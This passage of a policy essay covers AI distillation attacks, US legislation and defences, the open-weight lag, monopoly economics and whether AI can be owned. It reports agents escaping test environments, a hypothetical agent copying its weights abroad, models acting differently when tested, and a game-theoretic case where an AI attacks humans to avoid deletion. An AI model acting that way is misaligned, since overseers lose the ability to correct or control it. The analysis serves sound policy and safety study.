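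Just Security answers that the two kinds of conduct differ. The Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fake accounts to get past access restrictions, and authors can sue American developers in American courts. It adds that the US government has a security interest in keeping these abilities from China's armed forces, regardless of how American companies behaved.

The last point is sound, but it defends the government rather than the developers. It gives Washington a reason to act without showing that Anthropic has been robbed. The point about deception is better. A developer can consistently hold that anyone may learn from published text and that nobody may lie to get an account. It can't comfortably hold that learning from someone else's words is harmless when it does the learning and theft when a competitor does. The pirated books also make the contrast less clean than Just Security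 suggests, since Anthropic's critics were not complaining only about pages that their authors had put online for everyone. (What developers owe to the people who wrote their training data is a separate moral question.)

### Washington's response

The White House set out its policy on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, which Kratsios signed. The administration committed to telling American developers what it knows about the copiers, helping them agree on good defences, and exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable. It also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, including in open-weight models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, criticised the memorandum for naming no means of enforcement and not dealing with the copiers' access to advanced chips. Lawfare doubted that the memorandum would frighten China's laboratories.

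Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing American export rules don't cover unauthorised distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April, would fill part of the gap. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract American models' abilities and the networks that supply them with fake accounts. Officials would publish their names and vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to a company. The president could also freeze their property, but would not have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends that discretion, arguing that a threat the president can withdraw gives him something to bargain with.

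The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 after a session on 22 April. The bill drew criticism from both directions. IAPS wants it to go further and declare that the listed companies have stolen trade secrets, which would allow more sanctions. For the purpose of those sanctions, Congress would be deciding that copying a model's abilities from its answers can be trade secret theft, which the courts haven't settled.

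Other critics think the bill already goes too far. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that they object to defining an attack too heavily by breach of a developer's terms of service. These terms differ between companies and change often, so a developer could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also object that the government could put a company on the public list based largely on the accusing developer's claims, and want it to publish a summary of the evidence in each case. Finally, they want explicit protection for open-source work and safety research.

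These objections seem right, and changing the bill to meet them would barely weaken it, because the campaigns that prompted it involved large-scale fraud. The bill could also burden American businesses. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and firms that have built products on a Chinese open-weight model might be dealing with a sanctioned company.

Congress had not passed the Model Theft Act by mid-November. Its supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and by October the House had finished its version of that bill and a Senate committee had produced a draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass the act. Meanwhile, members of both parties proposed a milder measure that would have NIST, the government's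 standards institute, develop guidance on countering foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Even if the Model Theft Act passes, it won't give anyone ownership of a model's abilities. It is aimed at foreign companies, so an American rival that distilled Claude would still face a lawsuit with an uncertain outcome. Sanctions also couldn't recall a student model whose weights are already online.

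### How well technical defences work

A developer can try to make its model's answers less useful for training a student model. Jiang (2026) tested nine such defences in *DistillGuard*. Some reworded the teacher's answers, some replaced a share of them with wrong ones, and some cut the answers short or removed the working. Jiang trained a 7-billion-weight student on a 14-billion-weight teacher's answers to 10,000 questions, once with no defence and once with each of the nine, then tested each resulting student on mathematics, programming and conversation.

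In 26 of the 27 resulting comparisons, the student kept at least 93 per cent of the score it had reached with no defence. Replacing 30 per cent of the answers with wrong ones made the student slightly worse at conversation but hardly affected its mathematics or programming, and paying customers would have received the same wrong answers. Removing the worked steps from the answers was the one clear success, cutting the student's mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent. It did not protect programming ability, probably because a finished program contains most of the reasoning a student needs.

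Jiang's student was already competent before it was trained on the teacher's answers, and no defence could remove that competence, so the test may understate what the defences can do. But the test also favours the defences, because Jiang assumed the simplest possible copier. Libon and colleagues examined how much that assumption matters, using a defence that subtly alters the teacher's choice of words. Against the copier its designers had in mind, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's own by 20 per cent. Against better-equipped copiers, the student's loss could shrink to a few per cent. Libon and colleagues warn that a developer or regulator who relies on the first figure will overestimate how safe they are.

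These results matter for the September advisory, in which the three agencies suggest that developers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. If altered answers barely slow the student model down, the policy would harm those customers for little benefit.

Developers also try to catch copiers by monitoring accounts. Anthropic looks for coordinated traffic, bans the accounts behind it and asks users it suspects to prove who they are. This makes copying harder, but when Anthropic banned one set of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to another set. Developers could spot such networks sooner if they shared what they know, but Just Security reports that they hold back partly because they fear breaking antitrust law.

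Refusing to answer has worked better. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on distilling Fable's skill at computer intrusion because the model's safeguards kept interfering, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model instead. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A student model can learn only from answers that someone has obtained, so a developer can protect an ability by not selling it, but must then pay for the model some other way.

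## Whether one owner could monopolise general AI

A monopolist is the only seller of something for which buyers have no good substitute. Any system that does the same work would therefore break a monopoly on general AI, even if it wasn't a copy. But a developer that can't stop others from copying a model's abilities may still stay ahead of them, and a lasting lead could be worth as much as exclusive ownership.

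### The case against monopoly

The usual argument that nobody could monopolise general AI runs like this:

1. Software costs almost nothing to copy.
2. The methods for building a strong model spread, or rivals rediscover them.
3. Any serious competitor can get the data.
4. So rivals will soon match any leader.

The first premise, that copying is cheap, is true but supports the argument less than it seems to. Only someone who has a file can copy it, so cheap copying doesn't threaten a closed model while its weights stay private. It matters once a near-equivalent is public, as happened with Kimi K3. Cheap copying also helps the leader, which can serve the whole world with copies of one model.

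The second premise has the best evidence. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a closed model jumped ahead, and compares models on the tests that mattered at the time. OpenAI's o1-preview opened the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 matched it 8.5 months later. In the present era of AI agents, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. But three eras are a small sample, and the result depends on which model counts as the one to catch. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it, well over half the time they took to match o1-preview.

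Some of this speed comes from distillation, which a leader could reduce by selling less access to its models. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) attributes much of the catching up to distillation, but expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where a model improves through its own attempts at tasks.

The third premise is only partly true. Everyone can collect web pages, but a leading developer also has its customers' requests and corrections, and can pay for collections that others can't afford. Lambert would have expected the American leaders' larger budgets for compute and data to widen their lead over open-weight models, but he finds "relatively fine margins". He suggests that performance may rise with the logarithm of compute, which would mean that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of ability, and that having ten times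 as much compute adds only about 3.3 times as much ability as having twice as much.

Training a model takes chips, electricity and money as well as methods and data, so the argument shows at most that *well-funded* rivals will soon match a leader. A few such rivals are enough to prevent a monopoly, but most companies and countries won't be among them.

### How far behind the followers are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test scores. When Epoch required the open-weight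 model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The new figure lies well inside that interval, and the earlier one was averaged over levels of ability rather than over days, so the difference between them doesn't establish that the gap is widening.

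The gap in scores suggests a longer lag than four months. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 index points in 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier, meaning the best models available at a given time, has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace,

8 points ÷ 14 points per year × 12 months ≈ 7 months.

Others have measured the lag differently. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on another general index and looks up when a closed model first reached it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks models can complete. Two other studies measure the lag only in hacking and related skills: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security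 Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a version of Epoch's index.

| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
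| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |

The lag depends on the date it is measured. The lag that Raschka put at 93 days was 64 days on 4 November, when the weights of the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out. It then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag also depends on which country's models are counted, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

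Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on tests that developers can't see. An independent comparison in 2026 used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models took to match each score first reached by a closed model. They were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers of open-weight models train more heavily on tasks resembling the public tests, a bias that Epoch also acknowledges. Some of the difference may be spurious, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers the score.

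Private benchmarks still seem a better guide than public ones to whether one model can replace another at work, because public tests don't include a customer's own problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they kept using Fable for their daily work.

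Open-weight models have improved at cyber tasks, but so have the closed models they are trying to match. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between OpenAI's best models of March (157) and April (162). By then the frontier had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's own testing suggests that the cyber lag has shortened from the six to ten months it found through most of 2025. But AISI did not predict that open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, and a joint British and American evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

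### What unreleased models do to the lag

All these figures compare models that the public could use. If the leader finishes a model some time before releasing it, the real lag is longer:

real lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Cloutier and colleagues state that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable. If the measured lag is 122 days, or four months, and the follower publishes its own model 30 days after finishing it, then with Anthropic's delay the real lag is 122 + 114 − 30 = 206 days, nearly seven months.

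Epoch says it probably understates the gap, partly because its figures may leave out models that companies never release. This omission matters especially for the question of monopoly, because a company that hoped to dominate would have good reason to keep its best system for itself.

The lag behind the frontier can also overstate how long a monopoly lasts. It measures how soon everyone can download an ability, but the leader loses its monopoly as soon as one rival has a comparable system, which usually happens much earlier. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, a gap of about two and a half months at the recent rate of progress. Anthropic raised the record to 174 in November with Claude Fable 5.2.

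### The case for a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the standard example, since a second network under the same streets would double the cost of digging without bringing anyone more water. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable AI models also tends towards natural monopoly, because these models cost a great deal to train and little to run.

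If F is the fixed cost of developing a model, c the cost of serving one unit of output and q the number of units sold, the average cost of a unit is

F/q + c.

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to serve, and customers want a billion units of a million tokens each. A single firm has an average cost of $2 + $2 = $4 per unit. If two firms each develop a model and split the market evenly, their average cost is $4 + $2 = $6. A single firm serving the whole market can therefore charge $5 and make a profit, while a rival with half the market could not cover its costs at that price.

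If the market grows tenfold, the average costs fall to $2.20 for one firm and $2.40 for two, and the second firm has little to fear. Growth would therefore weaken a natural monopoly if the fixed cost stayed the same. But a larger market gives developers a reason to spend more on the next model, and if the fixed cost also rises tenfold, the averages return to $4 and $6. The economist John Sutton showed in the 1990s that industries which compete through advertising or research can stay concentrated for this reason, however large they become.

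Vipra and Korinek describe other pressures towards concentration. Data, compute and talent are scarce. One company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can. The first firm in the market has an advantage, though it has to keep investing to maintain it. A leading developer might also start competing with its customers and use its lead in models to gain an advantage over them. They expected intense competition behind the frontier.

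Korinek and Vipra's forecast for models behind the frontier has held up well. They also forecast that the frontier might end up with one producer or a small number, and so far it has a small number. They named OpenAI the clear leader in mid-2023, with Google close behind and Anthropic as "another player". By August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues described a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. Lambert counted four substantial providers of closed models. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among the leading developers but warned that economies of scale could lead to greater concentration.

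OpenAI's loss of its clear lead is hard to reconcile with a strong first-mover advantage. It doesn't refute the cost argument, though, because investors may have been willing to pay several firms' fixed costs, each investor hoping to back the eventual winner. If they lose patience, some developers will merge or stop building frontier models, and the next ten years will be less competitive than the past three.

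The assumption of low running costs has held up less well. An AI agent that works for hours uses a lot of computing time, and each task adds to the bill. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 at list price with Claude Opus. The developer's own cost may differ from that price, but it is unlikely to be close to zero. When a developer spends a larger share of its money on serving customers, a rival with fewer customers is at less of a disadvantage.

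Open-weight models also limit what a leader can charge. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. When Kimi K3 appeared, it ranked above Opus 4.8 on the Arena text leaderboard and cost 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Customers who don't need the latest abilities can therefore buy from someone else for less, and the leader can charge a monopolist's price only for what no other model can do yet.

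The leader's revenue may be enough to keep it ahead. At $65 billion a year, it takes in nearly $22 billion in four months, the length of Epoch's average lag. Even if only a fraction of that is profit, the leader can spend that profit on its next model before open-weight developers match its last one. But rivals have other sources of money. Google can pay for models with its advertising revenue, and it was three points from the top in October.

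User data may strengthen the leader in a similar way. More customers produce more examples of what works, and these improve the model, which attracts more customers. The small margins Lambert describes suggest this effect has been modest. It may be larger in long office tasks, where public data are scarce and the leaders' models seem further ahead than the benchmarks show.

### Chips and power

Compute is the one ingredient of AI that nobody can copy, and adding more requires factories and power stations that take years to build. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

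Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a seventh of an American rival's compute, in line with the national totals. Additions to the world's AI computing capacity double about every nine months. If better methods still halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, what a laboratory can achieve with its machines doubles roughly every 4.2 months. Making up a factor of seven takes 2.8 doublings, so the Chinese laboratory should be roughly a year behind.

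Most measurements put Chinese models much less than a year behind American ones. National totals are a crude guide to how much compute any single laboratory has, since American chips serve more customers and more competing developers, and Chinese companies can rent machines abroad. Distillation and flattering benchmarks could also partly explain why the gap looks so small. Still, a large advantage in compute has so far produced a surprisingly small lead.

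No AI developer is close to controlling the world's compute. The companies that rent machines to Anthropic could serve a competitor instead. Google designs its own chips with Broadcom, which doubled its shipments of their computing power in a single quarter, so even Nvidia has a large rival. The supply chain is narrowest further back. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, has been the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. If anyone has a monopoly over general AI's ingredients, it is these suppliers, and they don't build models. (What a government could do with power over such companies is a separate question.)

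Compute would become a stronger barrier if AI systems took over AI research. A laboratory's research staff would then consist largely of copies of its model, and its chips would limit how many copies it could run. A clever team can now partly make up for having fewer machines, but this would be harder against a rival with seven times as many equally clever researchers working around the clock.

### When a short lead could last

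A four-month lag matters more when progress is faster. In the blog post *On Kimi K3*, thezvi puts the model at least four months behind the frontier, and probably six, and notes that the lag has shrunk in months but "the months are denser now". If AI makes the leader's research ten times faster, four months contain 40 months of progress at the old speed.

Suppose the leading laboratory builds a system that can do AI research and starts working ten times faster. Four months later, it has done 40 months' worth of ordinary research, and the follower has just built a comparable system. The follower then also works ten times faster and covers those 40 months in four, so it remains four calendar months behind. The gap in ability shrinks again if progress slows for both, but widens if research keeps accelerating. At a hundred times the original speed, four months are worth 33 years of ordinary research.

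Acceleration alone doesn't make a lead permanent. The leader has to use the gap to do something that the follower can't undo four months later, such as buying up the next few years of chip production or sabotaging its rivals' data centres.

In the extreme case, one project's lead in technology and other resources would let it take complete control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a *decisive strategic advantage* in *Superintelligence* (2014). He judged how likely it is by comparing the gap between competing projects with the time a system takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it together. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen. Today's gaps of a few months would be decisive if the transition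 took days, but unimportant if it took decades.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949, and it did not take over the world. That precedent is somewhat reassuring, but Bostrom argues that human governments hold back because they are unsure of success and divided among themselves, and that an AI system pursuing a fixed goal might not hold back.

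There are several reasons to doubt that a leader's research would speed up so much, or that it would be alone in speeding up.

*Some work can't be hurried.* Suppose that AI makes 80 per cent of research ten times faster, but the remaining 20 per cent consists of waiting for training runs to finish. The whole then goes only

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times faster, and a lead of four months is worth about 14 months of ordinary progress instead of 40. More chips would shorten the wait, but they take time to build.

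*Discoveries may get harder.* If each advance takes twice as much research as the one before, three advances take 7 times as much research as the first alone (1 + 2 + 4), and four take 15 times as much. A leader that did ten times as much research would then make three advances, not ten.

An owner with the most advanced AI may lose its lead through theft or leaks. RAND thought the most capable states could steal the weights of an automated researcher, which would also give them its ability to speed up research. The owner could take the model off the internet and use it only internally, but staff could still pass on the owner's best ideas.

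If the leading developer sells access to its model, rivals can use the model to speed up their own research. A leader that wants this advantage for itself has to keep the model private and find another way to pay for its chips.

A follower may not need to match the leader. *Open-weight models* summarises Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 could turn unreleased security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A rival several months behind could still do a leader a lot of damage, and that threat might discourage the leader from trying to take over.

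These replies make a decisive advantage less likely, but they don't rule it out. The effects described in the first two would narrow the gap without closing it, and a large enough speed-up could outweigh both. The other replies depend on what people do. A leader that guarded its model well, had plenty of its own money and used the system only for research would avoid the problem of selling it and reduce the risk of a leak. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a leader from a company whose next product was delayed.

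### What one owner could keep to itself

The easiest monopoly to obtain is over a particular file of weights, which a developer with good security can keep to itself for years. But the file gives its owner little market power once a rival has trained an equivalent model, and the nearest rivals have recently been within a few months of the leader.

A monopoly on the most capable AI is more valuable but has been much shorter. Several companies have held the lead since 2023, and each has had to keep spending to defend it. This is the monopoly most likely to change, because it could become lasting if research accelerated sharply inside one company and the acceleration did not spread to others.

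Compute could support a longer monopoly, because a rival can't overcome a shortage of chips by downloading a file or hiring away an engineer. No present developer could buy enough of the world's supply, and the purchases would be hard to hide from the sellers. A group of chip suppliers, or a state that controlled them, could more plausibly hold such a monopoly.

Customers may be the most realistic thing for a company to monopolise. Lambert notes that many firms set up a model once and never replace it if it works well enough. A business that has built its software, records and staff training around one provider would find switching expensive even if a rival's model were equally good, so the provider could raise its prices by nearly the cost of switching. Vipra and Korinek raise a related worry, that developers may move into their customers' industries. A company could dominate in this way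 without owning the only strong machine intelligence, or even the best one.

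## Whether a system that acts for itself can be owned like a tool

A monopoly on general AI would be worth little if the monopolist couldn't make the system do what it wanted. The owner of a hammer doesn't have this problem, because the owner decides what it hits. But developers increasingly sell agents that work without anyone approving each step, and an agent can take steps its owner would have forbidden. Ownership is a set of rights against other people, so an owner can ask a court to order a competitor to stop using a model but has no legal way to make the model itself obey.

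Unlike a hammer, an agent might have interests of its own. If it did, owning it might be morally wrong, even with a valid legal title.

### Animals, employees and companies

People have long owned animals, which also act for themselves. The law often makes the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. In traditional English and American law, the keeper of a wild animal loses title to it once it escapes and regains its natural freedom. But a keeper knows roughly what a tiger can do, because tigers barely change from one generation to the next. A new model may have abilities that its developer hasn't discovered, and it can run in thousands of places at once. Unlike a tiger, it may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

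Like an AI agent, an employee understands instructions and can depart from them. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Employers keep control mainly through wages and the threat of dismissal, and the courts can punish an employee who steals. A model has no wages to lose and can't go to prison, so its developer has to rely on training and monitoring. The developer can also retrain or delete the model, which no employer can do to an employee, but this works only if the developer can reach every copy.

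The law already lets a company have owners and also act in its own name. Shareholders own the shares, while the company itself owns property, signs contracts and gets sued. But a company acts only through people, and much of the law's power over companies depends on prosecutors being able to question directors and judges being able to imprison them. An AI agent could do a company's work without any director knowing what it was doing.

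### How far a developer can vouch for its own model

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was unlikely from the models it had as of July. The argument relies on several claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from more limited misalignment. Anthropic says it could be wrong, for example if hidden abilities are stronger than it believes or if models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

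Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

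This is a limited endorsement, and it gets weaker as models improve. METR called its review "relatively lightweight". It worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a later review of the risk from AI systems speeding up AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, so limited capability may not be reassuring for long.

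In 2026, agents left their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes some of these cases, and *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses the pattern across the industry.

Suppose an agent went further and copied its own weights to rented machines abroad. Unlike the keeper of an escaped tiger, its developer would keep whatever rights it had in the weights. It could still object if a competitor used them, but it couldn't switch the agent off. A court might also make the developer pay for damage the agent caused, especially if the developer had been careless about confining it. Letting the developer escape liability by giving up its title would be a mistake, since companies would then disown their systems just as those systems became dangerous.

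The threat of liability gives a developer a reason to be careful, but only up to what the company is worth. A company worth $100 billion loses no more from a $10 trillion catastrophe than from a $100 billion one.

### Bryson's case for keeping AI systems as property

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks AI systems should be property and that people should build them accordingly. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that we fully own robots because we determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how they acquire their intelligence. She concludes that we should not call them persons or hold them responsible for what they do. She also thinks that humanising robots dehumanises real people further and leads to poor decisions about resources and responsibility.

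The title sounds like a defence of slavery, but Bryson agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, draws a conclusion about manufacturing from this:

1. If we manufacture something, we will own it.
2. We shouldn't own moral subjects.
3. So we shouldn't manufacture moral subjects.

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues that we can't simply discover whether AI deserves moral standing, because societies construct both their machines and their ethics. She concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". She thinks this leaves plenty of useful machines to build, because intelligence, defined simply as connecting perception to action, doesn't make something a moral subject.

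Bryson is persuasive about responsibility. A bank that uses an agent to reject loan applications shouldn't be able to blame the agent. Her premise that we determine a system's goals is harder to accept now. Developers influence those goals through training, but METR's review suggests that even a leading developer can't confirm what they are. A developer can still be responsible for goals it produced by accident, but this uncertainty makes it hard to follow Bryson's advice against manufacturing moral subjects. To follow it, a developer would have to know which features make something a moral subject. If it built one anyway, Bryson's second premise would count against the developer owning it.

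### Whether anyone could rightly own a system with interests

The owner of software may copy, alter or delete it at will. If the software had interests, these acts could harm it, and ownership would still permit them. Slavery was wrong even when the master was kind, partly because the slave's welfare depended on the master staying kind. The law classes AI systems as things, but that does not settle whether owning them is acceptable, because the law also denied full personhood to slaves and women for centuries.

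People own animals that can suffer, and many who oppose cruelty to animals don't oppose owning them. So a system's interests may justify limits on what its owner can do without ruling out ownership. The objection to ownership is much stronger if the system understands its position and has plans for its own future that the owner can overrule. A strong machine intelligence would probably understand its position, but it is less clear that it would have interests.

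Philosophers disagree about what a system needs in order to have interests that matter morally. Some think consciousness is enough, some also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and others think that having goals may suffice. Goals are the easiest of these to infer from behaviour. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing can talk about feelings whether or not it has any. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Anthropic describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain".

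Other critics reject the whole debate. They argue that robots aren't the kind of being that can be granted or denied rights, and that AI ethics should focus on the people existing systems affect. They may be right about priorities, but their argument doesn't show that no machine could ever have interests.

### Property rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for AI property rights on grounds that don't depend on whether AI systems can suffer. They argue that ownership itself puts people and capable AI systems in conflict. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner would do better with a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the law lets the owner delete or retrain the first system. A system that pursues its goals strategically therefore has a reason to resist.

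They model this as a game between humans and one AI system. To "attack" means to try to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting down or retraining the system. The numbers are illustrative payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| System attacks | 1,000 each | System 5,000, humans 0 |
| System leaves humans alone | System 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

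Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans attack, the system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Threatening the system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted.

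A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find it fragile. Humans would be giving the system part of what they could have taken from it. If a successful attack is worth 3,999 to humans rather than 5,000, no gift would satisfy both sides. The system needs at least 1,000 for obeying to be as good as fighting, which leaves humans with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they get by leaving the system alone. The system might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that made them give up so much.

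Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. A system could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. In their model, each such exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, while a side could gain up to 5,000 by attacking. But the parties can attack only once, whereas they can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001.

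The model ignores the fact that a later gain may be worth less than an immediate one, either because a party is impatient or because the trade might end. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would in general just mean more exchanges. That isn't true if the discount is steep enough. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, all future exchanges together are worth

3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000,

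and no number of them will reach 5,000. With a constant gain of 3, the discount has to be below 0.06 per cent per exchange. Gains that grew over time, as Salib and Goldstein expect, would relax this condition, but the result depends on the numbers more than their reply suggests.

Even when trade has the higher payoff, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (a payoff of 1,000 rather than nothing). Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while humans can still easily control the systems, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

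They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence is about people who will go on needing one another and whose abilities won't change much, while an AI system might become far more capable than its trading partners.

If AI systems became better than people at every task, people could still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who charges $300 to prepare Alice's tax return. Alice is the better tax preparer, but the return would take her half an hour, so she would give up $500 of legal work to save $300. For the same reason, a system might pay people for work it could do better itself, but it might not pay them enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein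 acknowledge that if people needed electricity that the system could put to more valuable use, it might gain more by taking the electricity than by trading.

Property rights could also help a system become powerful enough not to need trade. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights, such as bans on buying weapons or political influence and on improving its own abilities without human oversight. A system that broke the rules could lose its money. This threat might work against a system about as capable as people, but it is weakest against one already too powerful to punish.

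Critics may also worry that the rights would be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein reply that after a frightening attack people would unite to override those rights. That seems plausible, but it makes the original promise less convincing, because a system that had always kept its contracts might expect to lose its rights after a different system attacked.

Developers would also object, because a company that spends billions training a model expects to keep what the model earns. Many would not pay to build one that could leave and work elsewhere. People who want slower AI development might see that as an advantage of the proposal.

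### What the law says now

No country appears to treat an AI system as a legal person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot named Sophia, but that seems to have been a publicity gesture without practical legal effect. Salib and Goldstein say that under American law, AI systems have no rights or duties and belong to whoever creates them. The claim about ownership is too simple, given the doubts about copyright in weights, but no American law gives the system rights in the weights.

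Idaho passed a law denying AI legal personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's to land, plants and the weather. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes its sponsor, Cody Maynard, as saying that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would". The Regulatory Review counted bills pending in five other states that June. In September, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that the Kentucky proposal would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

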